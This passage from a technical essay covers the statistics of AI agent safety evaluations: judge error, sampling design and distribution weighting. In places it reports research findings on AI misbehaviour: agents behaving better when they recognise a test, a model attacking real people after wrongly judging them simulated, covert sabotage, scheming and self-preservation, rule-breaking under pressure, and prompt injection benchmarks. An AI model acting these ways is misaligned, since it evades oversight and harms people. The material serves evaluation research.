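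Lingo and Chhajer also propose a remedy in which the model estimates how likely another model would be to suggest the same idea, and the program discards any idea that scores 10% or more. The program also rejects near-duplicates of ideas it has already accepted. It rewrites the prompt for every batch to list recent ideas to avoid and, in some batches, neglected categories to fill. In their comparison, the method cut near-duplicates from an average of 5.6% to zero, at a cost of about 50 cents per 1,000 candidates. The zero is less impressive because the program rejects the same kind of near-duplicates that the measure counts, although Lingo and Chhajer report that the results also hold with a different embedding model.

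In a safety benchmark, this remedy would change what the average measures. The filter would tend to discard ideas that any model might suggest, such as updating a customer's address, and so would remove much of the ordinary work that makes up 90% of the usage mix. Each accepted environment would also depend on the earlier ones, so the zero-failure bound, which assumes independent draws, would no longer apply as it stands. The method is better suited to searching for many different failures than to estimating how often a system fails.

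Model-written tests can also be more varied than human-assembled ones. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) generates harmful content by having language models write as invented users, each with a persona. By two embedding-based measures, its scenarios were more varied than those in most of the eight fixed benchmarks it was compared with. Personas increased the variety of the generated comments with every model tried. A tester could draw personas for the simulated colleagues in the same way.

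Environments with widely spread embeddings may still not differ in the ways that matter. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) compares examples generated from expert-guided schemas with those from a simpler baseline. Nearly all the experts preferred the schema-based examples, which were longer and contained more complex social situations. But the two sets were "similarly non-diverse", and in interviews the experts described kinds of variety that the examples lacked and the usual diversity measures didn't capture. For the office agent, someone who knows the work could read a random sample of environments and note what gives the agent a reason to break the rule in each.

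### Errors by the judge

A larger sample reduces the Monte Carlo standard error, but it doesn't correct a judge that makes mistakes. Let the judge's *sensitivity* be the share of real violations that it flags, and its *specificity* the share of clean runs that it correctly passes. If the average violation rate is θ, the judge will on average report

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ)

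The first term comes from violations that the judge catches and the second from false alarms. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which sounds good. For system X under the usage mix, the observed rate is 0.9 × 0.57% + 0.01 × 99.43%, or about 1.5%. The same judge does much less damage to the scores on the hand-picked suite:

| System and environments | True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
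|---|---|---|---|
| X, hand-picked suite | 16% | 15.2% | 6% |
| Y, hand-picked suite | 3% | 3.7% | 26% |
| X, usage mix | 0.57% | 1.5% | 66% |
| A system that never violates | 0% | 1% | 100% |

Sampling from realistic use therefore requires a more accurate judge than a suite where failures are common, because almost every run is clean and could trigger a false alarm. With this judge, even a perfect system would have only a 5% chance of getting through the 299-draw test without a flag.

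A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 1.507% and the correct specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.57%. If the tester mistakenly assumes a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected rate is 1.1%, and at 98.5% it is less than 0.01%. The correction is useful only if the tester knows the specificity to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and forty transcripts are too few to establish that. Even if all forty were clean and the judge passed every one, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. To show that it is below 0.1%, someone would have to confirm that 2,995 transcripts were clean, and the judge would have to pass all of them. The rank correlation of 0.86 for Bloom's judge measures how closely its ordering of transcripts matches people's,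 not how often it raises false alarms.

Repeating the judgment doesn't solve the problem either. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times, GPT-5's scores varied considerably, while the Claude models' scores almost never changed. Averaging can smooth out variation like GPT-5's, but consistent scores can still be wrong, because a judge may misread a transcript the same way every time.

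Having people read the transcripts that the judge flags usually takes less work. In 10,000 runs of X under the usage mix, there would be about 57 violations. The judge would flag about 51 of them, along with 99 clean runs. Reading these 150 transcripts removes the false alarms and leaves a rate of 0.51%, which is slightly too low because the judge missed six violations. To estimate how many violations the judge misses, the tester also needs violations that someone found without it.

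The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar when it looked for cheating in its own evaluations. It revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, and presented the rates as lower bounds. A rate is a lower bound only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the misses. Without a human check, the office judge would produce 99 false alarms and six misses, so the observed rate would be far above the true one.

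For some safety properties, a tester can replace the judge with code, as Lee and colleagues did to check whether the protected item had changed. This requires an environment with actual files or records. When a language model makes up the tools' responses, as in Bloom, the transcript may include a report that a payroll record changed, but there is no database to inspect. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where the result depends on objective correctness, such as whether code works or whether the model really completed a task.

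### When the system recognises a test

A system may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers distinguished evaluation prompts from real-use prompts, and they correctly identified the safety evaluations of the time as tests. This suggests that something in those evaluation prompts looked artificial.

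Newer models often mention in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in December, reports that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it.

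Anthropic's system card (its published report on a new model) for Mythos 5.2 contains evidence on the last point. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's researchers looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic reports little in the system card about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

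In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, then added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single environment.

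Recognizing a test doesn't always make a system look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. This may fit with peralice's result, because the line added there also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

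This error can be as large as the error from a judge. Suppose X recognises nine in ten test environments as tests, and recognition cuts its violation rate to a fifth, about the same proportion as for Fable 5.2. Its measured rate under the usage mix would be 0.9 × 0.114% + 0.1 × 0.57% = 0.16% instead of 0.57%, however many environments the tester drew. If X instead misunderstood what the tests were for, as some of OpenAI's models apparently did, the measured rate could be too high.

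Discarding the runs in which a system says it suspects a test doesn't reveal how often it would misbehave in real use. When Gupta and colleagues removed transcripts with high scores for unrealism, invalidity or awareness of the test, the elicitation rate for self-preferential bias rose slightly. But an urgent payment with a missing signature and an unguarded payroll file looks more like a test than a change of address does, so the filter would probably remove more of the environments in which X misbehaves. As with broken draws, this changes how much weight each kind of environment gets. A system may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and the filter would then keep that run.

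A better approach is to make the environments harder to tell from real ones. Petri Bloom has a filter, off by default, that checks the auditor's messages for realism. If records of real conversations exist, a tester can also start from those, as Williams and colleagues did.

Bad behaviour in an artificial environment can still be informative. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if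 the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, since a model that makes this mistake in a test may also make it in real use.

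## How many environments to draw and how many runs to give each

Suppose the office can do 10,000 runs of system X. The tester could draw 10,000 environments from the usage mix and give X one run in each, or draw 100 environments and give X 100 runs in each. Both plans estimate the same average violation rate, but the standard error of the first is about a quarter of the second's. The tester can reduce the standard error further, without adding runs, by choosing how many environments of each kind to draw.

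### Two sources of error

Suppose the tester draws n environments independently and runs the system m times in each. The estimate θ̂ is the share of all nm runs that violate the safety property. It can differ from the true average θ_P because the sample contains too many or too few dangerous environments, or because the system happens to misbehave more or less often in the sampled environments than it usually would.

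In a single environment with violation rate r, the share of m runs that go wrong has variance r(1 − r)/m. Averaged over the environment distribution, this is σ²/m, where σ² = E[r(e)(1 − r(e))] is the *within-environment variance*. The rates also differ from one environment to the next, with variance τ² = Var[r(e)], the *between-environment variance*. The two add up, and averaging over n independent environments divides the sum by n:

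Var(θ̂) = τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

The Monte Carlo standard error is the square root of this variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and Milletarì and Kundu give the same formula for capability benchmarks. Drawing more environments reduces both terms, while adding runs in the same environments reduces only the second. If the total number of runs is fixed, so is the second term, and the best plan is to draw as many environments as possible.

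For X under the usage mix, again assuming that all environments of one kind share a rate,

τ² = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.09 × 0.02² + 0.01 × 0.3² − 0.0057² = 0.00090

and σ² = 0.00476. With 10,000 runs, the formula gives these results:

| Environments | Runs in each | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of drawing no blocked task with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.075 | practically 0 |
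| 1,000 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.31 | 37% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.68 | 82% |

The 37% is 0.99^100. The estimate will be near 0.27% if the 100 environments include no blocked task with a deadline, near 0.57% if they include one, and near 0.87% if they include two. In the first case, the tester gets no warning that such tasks are missing. The spread among the sampled environments suggests a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, and the resulting 95% interval, roughly 0.12% to 0.42%, excludes the true rate.

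Treating all 10,000 runs as independent is a similar mistake, because it gives 0.075 points whether the runs come from 10,000 environments or 100. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent's results on 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Pooling the 400 attempts gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3.

With one run per environment, the variance simplifies to θ_P(1 − θ_P)/n, regardless of how the rates vary across environments. When violations are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is about 1/√(number of violations). The 10,000 runs of X produce about 57 violations, so the standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% requires about 100 violations, or about 17,500 runs. If X's violation rate were one-tenth as high, it would require about 175,000 runs.

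### When to run an environment again

A tester who wants to know r(e) for a particular environment needs repeated runs there. A single violation in the payroll scenario shows that X can misbehave there, but not whether it does so always or once in fifty runs. A hundred runs would measure a rate of 30% with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Estimating τ² also requires at least two runs in some of the environments.

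Repeats are worthwhile, too, when environments are expensive, for example because a person has to check each one. If a new environment costs c_E and a run costs c_R, the number of runs per environment that gives the smallest error for the money is

m = √( (c_E/c_R) × (σ²/τ²) )

For X, σ² is about 5.3 times τ². If checking an environment uses as much of the budget as 20 runs, the best m is about 10 runs per environment. With a total budget equivalent to 10,000 runs, the tester could use 333 environments with ten runs each, for a standard error of 0.20 points, or 476 environments with one run each, for a standard error of 0.35 points. If checking an environment uses almost none of the budget, the formula gives an m below one, so a single run in each environment is best.

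The right number also depends on how consistently the system behaves within an environment. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate phone apps in DigiWorld, a benchmark that varies the stored data, the visual theme and the starting screen. The success rate was 0% in about 68% of the configurations and 100% in about 32%. When results are this consistent, τ² makes up almost all of the variance, and a second run in the same configuration adds very little. X is less predictable, so a second run adds more. With two runs each, 5,000 environments give 0.081 points, only slightly worse than 10,000 environments with one run each.

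Miller works out an intermediate case in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering each four times cuts it by half. If the same number of answers each went to a different question, the variance would fall by half and by three quarters, respectively. Repeating the same questions can't cut the variance by more than two thirds.

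New environments also make it harder to score well by memorization. D'Oro and colleagues wrote a script of about one megabyte that replays a recorded sequence of successful taps and clicks without using any information from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time, slightly more often than the frontier model whose actions it copied (70.6%). On DigiWorld, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%.

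### Spreading the runs over the kinds of environment

In a simple random sample of 10,000 environments, the number of blocked tasks with a deadline will usually be somewhere between 80 and 120. Since those tasks account for more than half of X's violations, this variation adds to the error. The tester can remove it by *stratified sampling*, which means fixing the number of draws of each kind in advance. If kind k has weight w_k in the usage mix, violation rate r_k and n_k draws with one run each, the estimate is Σ w_k r̂_k, where r̂_k is the observed rate for that kind, and its variance is

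Σ w_k² r_k(1 − r_k) / n_k

Drawing the kinds in exactly their usage proportions (9,000, 900 and 100) lowers the standard error from 0.075 to 0.069 points. The best allocation makes n_k proportional to w_k√(r_k(1 − r_k)), so that a kind gets more runs if it is common or if its outcomes are hard to predict:

| Kind of environment | Weight in the usage mix | Best share of the runs for X |
|---|---|---|
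| Ordinary | 90% | 62% |
| Blocked | 9% | 28% |
| Blocked with a deadline | 1% | 10% |

This reduces the standard error to 0.046 points. Simple random sampling would need about 27,000 runs to reach the same error. Legg and Veness used the same technique to save runs in their intelligence test. The formula still holds when environments of the same kind have different rates, because with one run in each, only the kind's average rate matters.

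The best allocation depends on the system. Y's violations are spread more evenly than X's, so its best shares are 85%, 12% and 3%, and stratifying only reduces the standard error from 0.077 to 0.075 points. Using X's best allocation for Y would give a standard error of 0.083 points, which is worse than not stratifying. Equal thirds would work reasonably well for X (a standard error of 0.054 points) but poorly for Y, because most of Y's violations happen in ordinary work.

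The tester doesn't know the rates beforehand and has to guess them from a small pilot. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it as long as every kind of environment gets some runs. If the pilot finds no violations in one kind, the formula assigns no further runs to it, even if it makes up 90% of the work. A tester can avoid this by setting a minimum number of runs for each kind. Some methods update the allocation as results arrive. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes one that chooses which prompt in a fixed set to run next. In the paper's experiments, it needed fewer samples than spreading runs evenly.

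### Comparing two systems

Measuring a rate is much easier than showing that two similar rates differ. Under the usage mix, X violates the property in 0.57% of tasks and Y in 0.59%, a gap of 0.02 percentage points. If the tester draws separate environments for each system, with one run in each, the variance of the estimated gap is

(0.0057 × 0.9943 + 0.0059 × 0.9941) / n = 0.01153 / n

Each system needs about 1.1 million runs for the 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) to be as small as the gap. Even then, the tester would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires 2.3 million runs of each system.

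Running both systems in the *same* environments usually helps, because a sample with too many dangerous environments then raises both rates, and part of the error cancels. Miller gives a formula for the number of shared environments. In the notation used here, for a gap of size δ, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap,

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_X²/m + σ_Y²/m) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of r_X(e) − r_Y(e) across environments, σ_X² and σ_Y² are the two within-environment variances, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Pairing makes ω² smaller when the two systems find the same environments difficult. If the two systems' rates are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.5, and there is no noise within environments, pairing halves the variance.

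For X and Y, pairing cuts the variance by only 2.4%, so the tester still needs 2.2 million environments. Most of the error comes from chance within each environment, which is independent for the two systems. Pairing requires nothing extra, so it is usually worth doing, but it helps much more when each system behaves nearly the same way from run to run in a given environment.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern across many pairs of language models. In paired comparisons, the noise from repeated answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging is useful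 there because the set of problems is small and fixed. A tester with a generator is still better off spending the same runs on new environments, which reduces both kinds of noise.

Before doing millions of runs, the tester should ask whether the overall gap matters. X and Y behave very differently in each kind of environment, and their averages are close only because the differences cancel under the usage mix. A few dozen runs of each system are enough to tell them apart on blocked tasks with a deadline, where the rates are 30% and 5%. Ordinary tasks, where X is safer, take about 3,000 runs of each.

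### Drawing rare failures more often

Some failures are too rare for any of these plans. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft. Under the zero-failure bound, it would take about three billion simulated flight hours without a failure to show that an aircraft meets this threshold.

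*Importance sampling* reduces that number by drawing from a different distribution Q, in which dangerous environments are more common than under P, and correcting for this afterwards. If the tester draws n environments from Q and runs the system once in each, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ z_i × P(e_i)/Q(e_i)

where z_i is 1 if run i violated the property and 0 otherwise. A violation in an environment that Q makes a hundred times more likely counts as a hundredth of a violation.

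In the earlier example of covert sabotage, a particular combination of circumstances comes up once in 100,000 draws, and the model then sabotages the work 55% of the time. If it never does so elsewhere, the true rate is 5.5 in a million. Ordinary sampling needs about 18 million draws to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the tester instead produces the combination deliberately in a tenth of the draws and draws the rest as usual, each sabotage counts as 1/10,000 of a violation, and about 1,720 draws are enough for the same precision.

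Engineers have used this method to test self-driving cars for a decade. The simulation in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) randomly varies how another car changes lanes, with the probabilities skewed to make rare events such as crashes more frequent. According to *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019), an earlier study matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with a thousandth of the samples. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues instead trained the simulated cars around the tested one to make a hostile manoeuvre at selected moments. Ordinary simulation would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate safety. Feng and colleagues report that their method greatly reduces this distance and keeps the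 estimate unbiased. In an office test, a simulated colleague could likewise insist on an exception at the worst moment, provided the tester knows how often real colleagues do so.

The correction requires the ratio P(e)/Q(e), which nobody can calculate directly for an environment that a language model wrote. The tester can avoid calculating it directly by having an ordinary program draw the main features and a language model then write the details from the same prompt. If the tester changes only the probabilities of the features, the details have the same probability under P and Q once the features are fixed, so that probability cancels from the ratio. For example, if the supervisor is away in 30% of blocked tasks under P and 60% under Q, a violation in a blocked task with an absent supervisor counts as half a violation.

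#### A failure region nobody thought to sample

*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that the estimate is unbiased only if Q gives some probability to every environment where a failure is possible under P. Even then, almost every sample can give an estimate that is far too low but looks precise. Suppose the model in the sabotage example also misbehaves every time in a second situation, just as rare as the first, that nobody has thought of. The true rate is then 15.5 in a million. The 1,720 draws have a 98.5% chance of missing the second situation, and the tester then reports about 5.5 in a million with a standard error a tenth that size. In the other 1.5% of samples, a single hit adds about 650 in a million to the estimate, which makes the average over all possible samples correct.

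*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that an estimated failure rate can be much too low while its error looks small. This happens when a system has two separate failure regions and the sampling distribution accounts for only one, so nearly all the failures in the sample come from that region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that users may have no way of noticing. Finding all the important regions first would solve the problem, but *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that this can be impractical when environments have many features, as office tasks written in ordinary language do.

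A tester can at least report how weakly the sample limits the risk in unknown regions. In the sabotage example, about 1,550 of the draws came from the ordinary distribution. If none of them produced a violation outside the known combination, the zero-failure bound puts the rate elsewhere below 0.19%, which is about 350 times the estimate. The 1,720 draws therefore measure the known danger well, but nearly all of the risk could lie outside it. Only more ordinary draws, or a search that finds the other regions, can lower the limit.

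### Statistical guidance for AI evaluations

Miller's paper is the usual starting point for error bars on AI benchmarks. It recommends reporting a standard error and the number of questions with every score, comparing models question by question, and calculating beforehand whether an evaluation is large enough to detect the difference of interest. It also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and, in one of Miller's examples, triples the variance between questions.

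Miller's formulas are based on the assumption that the questions are a random sample from a much larger unseen population. This is true of environments drawn from a generator, where the population is the stated distribution. For most benchmarks, the assumption is convenient but false, because people chose the questions.

The simplest formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about one text, and a model that misunderstands the text may get them all wrong. Miller therefore recommends *clustered* standard errors. For each group of related questions, the tester adds up the scores' deviations from the overall average and squares the total. The tester then sums these squares and divides by the square of the number of questions to get the square of the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts, clustering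 made the standard error three times as large. A generated scenario and its variations should likewise count as one group.

Agent benchmarks often have more than two levels. DigiWorld has 15 apps, each with multiple task templates. Each template has many configurations, and each configuration is run several times. D'Oro and colleagues recommend a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which repeatedly redraws the data at random, level by level, and measures how much the score changes. In their test on simulated results, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 17% of the time when they redrew only the runs. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the task templates raised it to 95%. They never redraw the apps, because people chose those, so the intervals don't account for how the score might change on other apps.

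*Position*, a 2025 paper about benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, argues that the usual formula for the standard error works with thousands of examples but tends to understate uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised benchmarks. Large safety tests can have the same problem because violations are rare. If X has no violations in 299 runs, the estimated violation rate is 0% and the formula gives a standard error of zero. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, a standard alternative that still works when every run has the same outcome. After 299 runs without a violation, it extends from 0% to 1.3%.

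More recent guidance favours *hierarchical models*, which estimate the rates of all groups together and assume that they come from a common distribution. Each group's estimate therefore uses information from the others, which is called *partial pooling*. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) published *HiBayES*, a Bayesian version with free software, for the UK AI Security Institute. It is meant for expensive agent tests, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones. When the amount of data varied, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that redraws whole groups. The models in that comparison are part of the HiBayES software.

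Partial pooling can understate the risk in the most dangerous kind of environment. Suppose 1,000 draws from the usage mix include ten blocked tasks with a deadline, and X breaks the rule in three of them. Ten runs are weak evidence, so a hierarchical model will tend to pull that 30% towards the much lower rates of the other kinds. This makes sense if the kinds are similar, but here it would make the estimate too low. It is safer to draw more environments of that kind.

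Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) present a related hierarchical method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as NIST explains in *New Report*, a summary of their work. Some of the 22 models they tested differed significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Their method gives narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

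The method also estimates the two variances separately. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their answers to any one question were more consistent across runs, but their scores varied more between questions. A tester would therefore gain less from repeating the table questions than from repeating the fallacy questions.

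None of these methods removes errors that all the runs share. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks that use language models as judges, where a judge may systematically favor one system over another. This error shrinks only with more judges, not with more test items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers software that corrects confidence intervals for a judge's mistakes, and warns against running statistics on raw judge scores.

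## When the choice of distribution decides the result

Like a judge's error, the error from a poorly chosen environment distribution is shared by all the runs, and it can be much larger. In the table below, office agents X and Y have the same violation rates as before in each kind of environment, and only the weights given to each kind change.

| Ordinary / blocked / blocked with a deadline | X | Y |
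|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% (the usage mix) | 0.57% | 0.59% |
| One third each | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 99% / 0.9% / 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.51% |

Between the last two rows, X's score changes about 73-fold and Y's about fourfold. The ranking also flips, with X breaking the rule about five times as often as Y under equal weights but less than a third as often under the 99% mix. Almost all of the change in X's score comes from the blocked tasks with a deadline, which contribute 10 of its 10.7 percentage points under equal weights and 0.03 points under the 99% mix.

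To find where the ranking flips, keep ordinary and blocked tasks at ten to one and let t be the share of blocked tasks with a deadline. Then

θ_X = 0.273% × (1 − t) + 30% × t

θ_Y = 0.545% × (1 − t) + 5% × t

X and Y are equally safe at t = 1.08%, with X safer below that share and Y safer above it. The usage mix sets t at 1%, which makes X safer, but Y would be safer if the true share were 1.1%.

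Drawing more environments reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the error from using the wrong distribution. A million runs under the usage mix would give X's score a 95% margin of error of 0.015 percentage points. But if 2% of the office's tasks are actually blocked with a deadline, X's rate there is 0.87%, which is 0.30 points above that score, or twenty times the margin of error.

Better information about the office does help. Suppose the tester got the 1% from a log of 1,000 tasks, ten of which were blocked and had a deadline. The Wilson interval for that share is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which gives a range of 0.43% to 0.82% for X's score. The tester would need about 61,000 logged tasks to tell 1% from 1.08%.

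### When the weights matter

Replacing the distribution P with another distribution Q changes the score by

θ_Q − θ_P = Σ (q_k − p_k) r_k

where p_k and q_k are the weights of kind k. The change can't be larger than the share of the weight that moves, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest violation rates. Going from the usage mix to equal thirds moves 57% of the weight. Y's rates are at most 4.5 points apart, so its score can change by at most 2.6 points, and it changes by 1.6. X's rates are 29.9 points apart, which allows a change of 17 points, and the actual change is 10. A system with nearly the same violation rate everywhere will get nearly the same score under any distribution.

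Changing the weights can change the scores of X and Y without changing which one ranks higher. If Y's rate on ordinary tasks were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, Y would do at least as well as X in every kind of environment, and no weighting of the three kinds could put X ahead. This holds only as long as the mix within each kind stays the same. Suppose half of the blocked tasks lack a signature and half involve a locked file. X might break the rule in 3% of the tasks that lack a signature and 1% of those with a locked file, and Y in 0.5% and 1.5%. Y is then better on blocked tasks overall, 1% against 2%, but worse in an office where nearly all the obstacles are locked files.

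Some choices of distribution don't matter. In the meta-analysis simulations of *Exploring Consequences of Simulation Design for Apparent Performance of Statistical Methods*, the way of generating the data often changed the conclusions, but the choice between two distributions of the studies' sample sizes had essentially no effect. This would have been hard to guess without trying both.

The same question arises when a benchmark combines several measures into one score. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, multiplies a safety score by a weighted average of task completion and robustness to errors. The paper recalculated every published score with the weight on completion varied from 50% to 100%. The scores changed, but the rankings by average score barely did. Their Kendall correlation with the original ranking, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, never fell below 0.93.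 Rankings based on a fixed pass mark changed more, because the new weights pushed borderline attempts across it. The check did not vary the influence of safety, which multiplied the rest of the score in every version.

Testing a ranking against one alternative set of weights may not be enough to show that it is robust. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 language models on how well they imitate people answering surveys. When it weighted the five components of the score equally, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, but under another set of weights the correlation was only 0.50. Under every weighting, simple statistical models fitted to the survey data scored better than all the language models.

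The weights largely decide the result when systems fail in different environments. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran models on several existing benchmarks. One, InjecAgent, hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Another, ODCV-Bench, tests whether an agent violates constraints to reach a performance target.

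| Model | Failures on InjecAgent | Failures on ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 45% |

The 95% intervals of the two models don't overlap on either benchmark, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If a tester pooled the two kinds of test, Llama would look safer when hidden instructions made up less than about 41% of the mix, and Gemini would look safer above that. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent meets either situation at work. The 42% also depends on how strong the attacks were, because Li and colleagues used a stronger version after the basic one produced almost no failures in most models.

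The weights also largely determine the result when failures are concentrated in one kind of environment and nobody knows how common that kind is. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which removing a single tool from the environment lowered the rate of scheming (here, behaviour such as self-preservation and acquiring resources) from 59% to 3%. The average rate would be 31% if half of the environments had the tool, and 3.6% if one in a hundred did.

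### Checks that need no new runs

Testers who stored the kind of environment and the outcome of each run can use those records to find out how much the distribution matters. They can report the violation rate for each kind of environment, along with the number of draws behind it, so that readers can apply their own weights. For example, if 85% of an accounting office's tasks are ordinary, 10% are blocked and 5% are blocked with a deadline, the office can calculate that X would break the rule in 1.8% of its tasks and Y in 0.8%, without running either system.

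#### The weight at which the conclusion changes

The next step is to find the weight that would overturn the conclusion, as with the 1.08% above. This weight differs between conclusions. The claim that X alters records without authority in fewer than 1% of tasks holds until the share of blocked tasks with a deadline reaches 2.4%. The same claim about Y holds until that share reaches 10%. A tester who is confident that the share is below 2% can therefore state that both systems meet the 1% limit, but not which is safer.

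Weighting violations by the harm they do can also change the conclusion. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks weight their scenarios by stakes as well as frequency. Suppose a violation under a deadline does ten times as much harm as any other, because nobody has time to notice and reverse it. Under the usage mix, X then does about 3.3 units of harm per hundred tasks and Y about 1.0, although their violation rates are almost equal.

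#### Reweighting to another distribution

A tester can also recalculate the whole score for another distribution by weighting each run, as in importance sampling. The weight is w = P(e)/Q(e), where P is now the new distribution and Q is the one that produced the runs. If the tester drew the three kinds equally often and wants a score for the usage mix, an ordinary run counts 2.7 times, a blocked run 0.27 times and a run with a deadline 0.03 times.

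Such unequal weights waste some of the runs. The usual measure of the loss is Kish's *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which is the number of equally weighted runs that would carry about as much information. Here it is 41% of the sample, so 10,000 runs count as about 4,100. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweights test questions to compare how well language models' confidence matches their accuracy, uses 50% as a warning level. In 115 of its 120 comparisons the share was at least that high, and the lowest was 14%. The office example would trigger the warning.

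The formula is a rough guide to precision because it uses only the weights, not the outcomes. With 3,333 draws of each kind, Y's reweighted score is about as precise as a score based on 4,750 direct draws from the usage mix, which is close to the formula's estimate. X's reweighted score is as precise as one based on 19,000 direct draws, because the even sample contains many more of the tasks in which X's behaviour is hardest to predict.

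Reweighting in the opposite direction reduces the effective sample size much more. Draws from the usage mix keep only 8% of their effective size when reweighted to equal thirds, because the few tasks with a deadline then count for a third of the result. If several offices with different work will use the same runs, it is safer to draw the kinds of task evenly and reweight for each office.

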